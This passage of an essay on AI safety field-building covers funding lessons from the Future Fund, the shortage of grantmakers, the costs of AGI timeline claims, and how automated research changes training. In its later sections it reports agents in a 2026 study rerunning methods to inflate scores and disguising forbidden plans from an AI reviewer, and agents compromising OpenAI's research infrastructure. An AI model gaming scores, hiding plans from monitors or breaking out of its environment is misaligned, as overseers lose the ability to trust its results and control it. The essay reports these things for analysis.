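Bankman-Fried's fraud, for which a jury convicted him in 2023, caused most of the harm to grantees. A fund that took six months to decide on each grant would have lost its money on the same day, and would have disappointed fewer people only because it had funded fewer. More careful review of applications would not have exposed the fraud, because reviewers examine the applicants and not the donor.

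Dependence on one donor was a separate problem. The fund had not disclosed an endowment, and most of its money came from a man whose wealth was tied up in FTX and related firms. Even without fraud, a bankruptcy could have stopped the grants. The field still has this weakness, since Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Anthropic's staff could become a second large source, but until they sell their shares, their donations will depend on how one company performs. They could protect grantees by selling first and promising several years of support only from money they already hold.

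Speed had its own drawbacks. The short application period favoured people who already knew the funders. When the fund launched, a commenter warned that a small team judging many brief proposals quickly might rely too much on applicants' reputations. The fund also kept most regrantors' names private, which protected them from flattery but made favouritism harder to detect.

The foundation's administration was not ready either. Staff at several University of California campuses had to ask publicly for its address or legal details, and the Irvine campus could not confirm that the foundation was a registered charity, as state tax law required. A few more weeks of preparation could have fixed this without slowing later grants.

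### Why it takes time to build an organisation that lasts

A lasting organisation can survive a wrong forecast. 80,000 Hours pushed back its expected date for AGI and kept its strategy, and Kairos went from doubting its work with students to expanding it. Both already had staff and contacts they could redirect, which a one-off programme lacks. Staff also build up knowledge that is hard to pass on in writing. Zurek thinks that field-builders need a detailed sense of who does what in the field and why, and that reading groups cannot teach it.

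Few such people work in grantmaking. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he says they often miss promising opportunities because they have no time to look into them. Suppose the total is now $300 million and Anthropic's staff add $1 billion. If each grantmaker still handles the same amount, the field will need more than four times as many grantmakers.

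Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Even if every team grew as fast as Longview, the number of grantmakers would take about a year and a half to quadruple. Zurek suspects that faster growth would lower quality, though she stresses that this is a guess and that no foundation has said so. Regranting is one way around the shortage of grantmakers. The Future Fund had only a handful of staff and used more than 100 outsiders to extend their reach.

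Many new grantmakers are also quite junior. Hazell's job at Coefficient Giving was his first full-time post in AI safety after graduate school. Critics complain that people who fund AI policy work have rarely done any advocacy. A grantmaker who spoke to Zurek replied that advocates often cannot tell which of their efforts worked, so they learn less from experience than one might expect. The grantmaker added that moving senior people into grantmaking takes them away from other work where they are badly needed. This grantmaker had also started young, and so had a personal interest in defending the practice.

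Organisations struggle to find managers too. They can hire accountants and lawyers from other fields, but someone who runs a programme usually has to understand AI safety. A head of operations needs both that understanding and experience, and without such a person an organisation may be unable to take on more researchers. In 2026 the research centre Constellation was looking for a new chief executive. Zurek has heard of several organisations that spent a long time looking for a leader. She suspects the shortage is larger than it looks, because when nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take the job out of duty.

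The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker. Zurek guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few of these have much impact. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures help people start organisations, and she knows of none that has reported too few good candidates. But founders usually need a reputation to get into an incubator or raise money, and they usually earn it through research. This shuts out people who would be better at running an organisation than at doing experiments.

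Fear of failure may put off others. One reader of Bergal's post proposed a kind of insurance in which a funder would promise selected founders $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their project failed and they could not find another decent job. A funder could owe one person at most $300,000, but the reader expected the real cost to be far lower because most people good enough to qualify would find work within months.

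New programmes also train field-builders. Zurek, who trained at Astra, cannot imagine how an outsider could learn the work without a similar opportunity. She has high hopes for another new programme, the Generator Residency. She accepts that experienced field-builders exist in other fields, but thinks employers have no obvious place to find them. A commenter disagreed and pointed to environmental groups such as the Sierra Club, which is more than 130 years old and has about four million members. The commenter said many networks of such organisers are on LinkedIn.

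### What an early date costs if it is wrong

A movement that says AGI will arrive by a certain year may lose its audience if it doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of programmes normally recruits 100 people a year, and raises this to 120 by announcing that AGI will arrive within two years. If the prediction fails, recruitment falls to 60 a year for the next five years. The announcement gains 40 people in the first two years and, if it is wrong, loses 200 later. If every recruit counts equally, the announcement is worth making only if the chance of early arrival is above 80%. If a recruit does five times as much good when arrival is early, the threshold falls to about 44%.

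In one forum debate, a critic argued that effective altruists had relied on weak scholarship and greatly overestimated how close AGI was. The critic cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Another participant agreed that the movement would lose some credibility, but replied that many of these researchers might still give AGI a chance of 10% or more, and that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify the current effort. The survey doesn't settle the disagreement, because respondents were asked about a method, not a date, and AI has advanced a good deal since then.

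Others objected that 10% is not enough by itself. The right amount of effort also depends on how likely AI is to arrive later, and on how likely and how harmful other catastrophes are. Money for AI safety might otherwise go to reducing the risk of nuclear war, for example. Some AI policies could also do harm, so a funder needs a reason to think that a particular project helps, as well as a reason to worry about AI.

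The reply about a 10% chance defends the work well, but it doesn't justify announcing an early date. People can argue for urgent work without one, as the Future Fund's own history shows. William MacAskill, one of its staff, wrote in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that AGI might be more than fifty years away, and cited an estimated 8% chance of it arriving by 2036. The fund still committed about $20 million to AI in its first four months. A student group can likewise tell new members that AGI may come within three years or take twenty. It might recruit slightly fewer people this year, but it would have much less to explain in 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived.

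### Which decisions can people undo?

Speed makes most sense when mistakes are easy to undo, but time lost by waiting can't be recovered. The Future Fund wanted projects that "start out no larger than they need to be" and can expand after early success. This is a good way to combine speed with care, because a funder can begin quickly and decide later how much to commit.

A small grant for a student's summer research passes this test easily. If it goes badly, the funder loses a few thousand dollars and the student returns to university in the autumn, so a decision within 72 hours is reasonable. A grant that leads somebody to turn down a permanent job or leave a degree is harder to reverse, and the recipient bears most of the loss. The funder can still decide quickly, but it should pay the whole sum at the start or hold it in reserve. Where possible, the recipient should take leave instead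 of resigning.

Constellation's choice of a chief executive is much harder to undo. A poor chief executive could lose good staff or damage relations with the groups that work there, and the board might need a year to notice and find a replacement. If transformative AI were three years away, that would be a third of the time left. Searching for a few more months is worthwhile if somebody can run the centre in the meantime.

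A public prediction is even harder to take back. By the time it proves wrong, people may have left university or quit jobs because of it, and opponents can quote it for years. Publishing a range of dates with probabilities instead of a single year takes no extra time.

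## Training researchers while AI learns to do research

An engineer who applies to a fellowship in early 2027 will probably start regular safety work in early 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If OpenAI meets its target, the engineer will have only a few months to contribute before AI can do much of the same work.

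### Will newcomers ever catch up?

In 2026 a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research, because AI will improve faster than they do. The commenter expected AI to surpass top experts at virtually all tasks in 2028, and would already give less priority to programmes for beginners.

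If the half who fall behind contribute nothing, the fellowship in the break-even example produces only half as much work, and its horizon rises from two years to three. The extra year is a serious loss for a funder who expects AI to take over research in 2028.

One reply was that very little of the field's impact comes from its research, and that most comes from helping people understand AI and what is at stake, with some from tools that help governments and companies coordinate. The counter-argument was that research ability still matters early in a career, because mentors gain little from a newcomer who cannot help with their work. But both sides accepted that the objection applies much less to policy and communication.

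Another reply was that newcomers use AI too, so they don't need five years of experience if a model can fill the gaps in their knowledge. This is true up to a point, but someone who understands little about AI safety may end up managing a group of AI agents, and another agent could soon do that job.

A newcomer can be worse than AI at research overall and still be useful, as long as there remains some necessary part that agents do badly or that people are unwilling to leave to them. Experiments from 2026 give some idea of what those parts are.

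### Research with a score to improve

Agents do best when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried a similar approach on ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

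For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

Share closed = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

For example, a rise from 40% to 85% on a benchmark closes three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten faults, and the top methods also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had not seen.

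Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the faults, and was given up to eight hours. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour for each agent, that time cost about $128, not counting the computing power for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

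Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of so many noisy results also overstates the agents' performance. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human method.

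Human guidance did not help the agents either. In 30 further runs, they started from one of the researchers' ideas and did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. The researchers had worked in technical safety for two and a half years on average, so a new fellow is unlikely to do better than they did at inventing methods for problems like these.

However, people had made the problems suitable for agents by choosing the faults and checking about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand for each candidate benchmark. The choice of benchmarks mattered because agents that worked to improve only one benchmark found methods that did not generalise.

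### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Answers to these questions could not be scored automatically. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using an AI model, and further credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

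The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

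The agents also had other AI tools review their drafts, and the reviews identified many of the problems the authors later raised. The agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the papers.

The main agents in this study used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that performed very well for Chen and colleagues. The difference in results suggests that a reliable score makes up for much of the judgement the model lacks. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own methods.

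We also learn little about newcomers from the study, because nobody gave them the same task. A new fellow would probably also fail to write a paper worthy of NeurIPS in six days. The original authors had spent months on their questions, so we can fairly conclude that the agents lacked the judgement of experienced researchers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### Where OpenAI's researchers still step in

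OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the intervention figure excludes tasks whose outcome was unclear.

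High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. This may mean that agents plan badly, or only that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and limit progress. If so, people who are good at those tasks will become more valuable, while people who mainly run experiments will become less so.

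### Which skills are worth teaching

Agents are good at improving an existing score, and five of them may be able to do in a day what takes a fellow three months. People should therefore learn to decide what to score. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one. A fellow who finds such a fault and builds a good test for it gives agents a new score to improve.

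Judging results takes more than checking whether a method passed. All ten of the agents' chosen methods passed a test for damage to the models' general abilities, but they all lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The test had too few questions to distinguish drops of this size from chance, so it could rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

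Supervising agents also means watching for cheating. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. The reviewer that confirmed the cases used the same model as the agents, and Anthropic warns that future models may hide cheating better.

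Security matters more when agents run experiments on their own. In July OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Somebody has to build research environments that agents cannot break out of, and recheck them as the agents improve. Policy skills should also keep their value, because officials and companies will still have to agree on what to do.

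People usually learn to judge research by doing its simpler parts, which agents are taking over. The Information reported in July that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. It expected human internships at the company to be scarce. If other employers also offer few internships, fellowships will become more important as places to practise, but mentors will have less reason to take fellows on.

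Fellows can practice research without doing everything by hand. Kirgis and colleagues published the expert reviews of the agents' work and, for one of the two questions, the agent's paper and detailed logs. A fellow could review that paper, compare their review with the one by the original authors, and then look in the logs for where the work went wrong. This would take days instead of months.

### What programmes have changed

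MATS has made the clearest change in selection. In the application round that closed on 6 September 2026, candidates for its empirical track face one or two standard assessments of technical implementation and "research taste" (a sense of which questions and methods are promising). Testing for research taste makes sense when agents can write much of the code, but MATS also had another good reason to look beyond coding, because scores on its earlier coding test did not predict how mentors later rated fellows.

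ARENA, a machine-learning course in London for people moving into AI safety, still teaches technical skills directly. According to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*, the course in May and June 2026 began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on how language models work internally, reinforcement learning, and testing models, followed by a week on their own projects. Although ARENA had expanded its curriculum, it taught much the same skills researchers needed before agents could write code.

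*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests replacing much of the teaching with short research projects, along with lessons in project management and AI safety strategy. Participants might also spend a week improving open-source software with its maintainers. The proposal mentions AI-written code as a growing reason to learn what good software looks like.

Other programmes have changed what their participants work on. Chen and colleagues did their study in the Anthropic Fellows Program. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which describes an agent that finds and corrects safety failures with little human help, came from the same programme. SPAR has offered a project on automating conceptual reasoning, led by Fin Moorhouse of Forethought. Fellows on projects like these learn how agents fail while building them, which seems good preparation for supervising them. The projects may also mean that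 the next fellows' own research is needed for less time.

### Work that cannot wait for better AI

If AI will soon do safety research cheaply, a funder might save its money and pay for AI labour later. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued against leaving the work until late. He defines endgame safety as work that people did not or could not do until the last moments before dangerous AI, or even after it arrives. He accepts that some of it has to wait, since nobody can check the code of a system that doesn't exist yet, but he thinks this doesn't justify leaving most of the work to the end.

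Byrnes grants that later researchers will know more about the systems they have to make safe, but they will also be in a hurry, because somebody less careful may release a dangerous system if they don't act quickly. Most work does not go ten times as fast with ten times as many people. New concepts may take years to work out, and persuading others of them may take years more. Organisations need time to build and test complicated tools, and to find and train good staff.

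Some discoveries would also come too late to use. Researchers might see a model deceive them and not know how to prevent it. They might find that the only solution is to abandon the whole approach, with no time left to start again. An early hint of the problem could have led developers to choose a different approach from the beginning.

AI labour helps most with the need for staff. A company that has one good automated researcher can run many copies of it without recruiting or training anyone. It can also build tools faster, though some tests will still take time. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when agents work for days at a stretch, so researchers may need many long runs to observe them.

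It is less clear that AI can speed up conceptual research. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were poor at judging whether they had answered a question. A reader of Byrnes's post worried that companies would automate the safety research that is easiest to automate and neglect the central problems. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* also treats evaluating the output as a main difficulty, but suggests using automated researchers to test and improve evaluation methods. That could work if people can check the early results well enough to know which methods to trust.

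AI speeds up agreement between people less than it speeds up other work. Suppose a new safety standard takes two years, with 18 months of research and six months of negotiation between governments. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the negotiation, the standard takes 7.8 months. A second standard that needs six months of research and 18 months of negotiation would take 18.6 months. A funder that expects excellent automated researchers within a year should therefore still start the second standard much earlier.

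Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives similar examples of work to begin now. Governments could ensure that data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry are spread across democratic countries. Developers could build AI tools for collective decisions early enough that people already use them widely when AI progress becomes very fast.

People also have to decide how much AI labour goes to safety. The same reader of Byrnes's post imagined three leading companies, one focused on safety, in which case perhaps a third of automated research would go to safety. If five less careful companies caught up over the next two years, the share would fall to an eighth. The reader offered this as a possible reason to want the endgame sooner, but said it rested on several doubtful assumptions, including that AI could do the most important safety research.

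Byrnes's argument gives field-builders a reason to train people before the endgame, so that they already understand the problem when employers need them in a hurry. It is a better argument for training people in policy, security and research judgement than for training more people to run standard experiments.

### Faster training and less time to use it

Automation can shorten both a newcomer's training and the time in which their work matters. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Colleagues there say agents are very good at solving such problems. A fellow with similar help could finish the technical part of a first project faster and need less of a mentor's time.

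The invented example below shows when faster training makes up for a shorter period of useful work. Months run from the start of training, and one unit of output is what a person without AI produces in a month.

| Newcomer | Months of training | Month in which AI takes over the work | Output per month | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any researcher, without automation | 12 | None before month 48 | 1 | 36 |
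| Runs experiments, with AI | 8 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Judges results and supervises agents | 12 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Works on policy, with AI | 12 | None before month 48 | 1.2 | 43 |

Transformative AI arrives in month 48 in every case. The person who runs experiments trains fastest and doubles their output with AI, but achieves the least because AI takes over the job after ten months. The supervisor trains for longer and achieves more than twice as much.

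The ranking depends on how fast AI automates these jobs. If AI took over none of them before month 48, the person running experiments would produce 80 units and the supervisor 72. A fellowship that teaches people to run experiments with agents and judge the results would prepare them for either case. Newcomers who are years away from starting research gain less from AI tools, because a pupil still has to finish school even if an AI tutor halves the time needed to learn programming.

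For a research fellowship, the break-even calculation therefore ends when AI takes over the work its fellows do, which may be well before transformative AI. A funder can estimate that date separately for each kind of work. It should also ask fellowships how their recent graduates spend their time, because one with the title "researcher" may mostly run experiments or mostly decide which ones to run.
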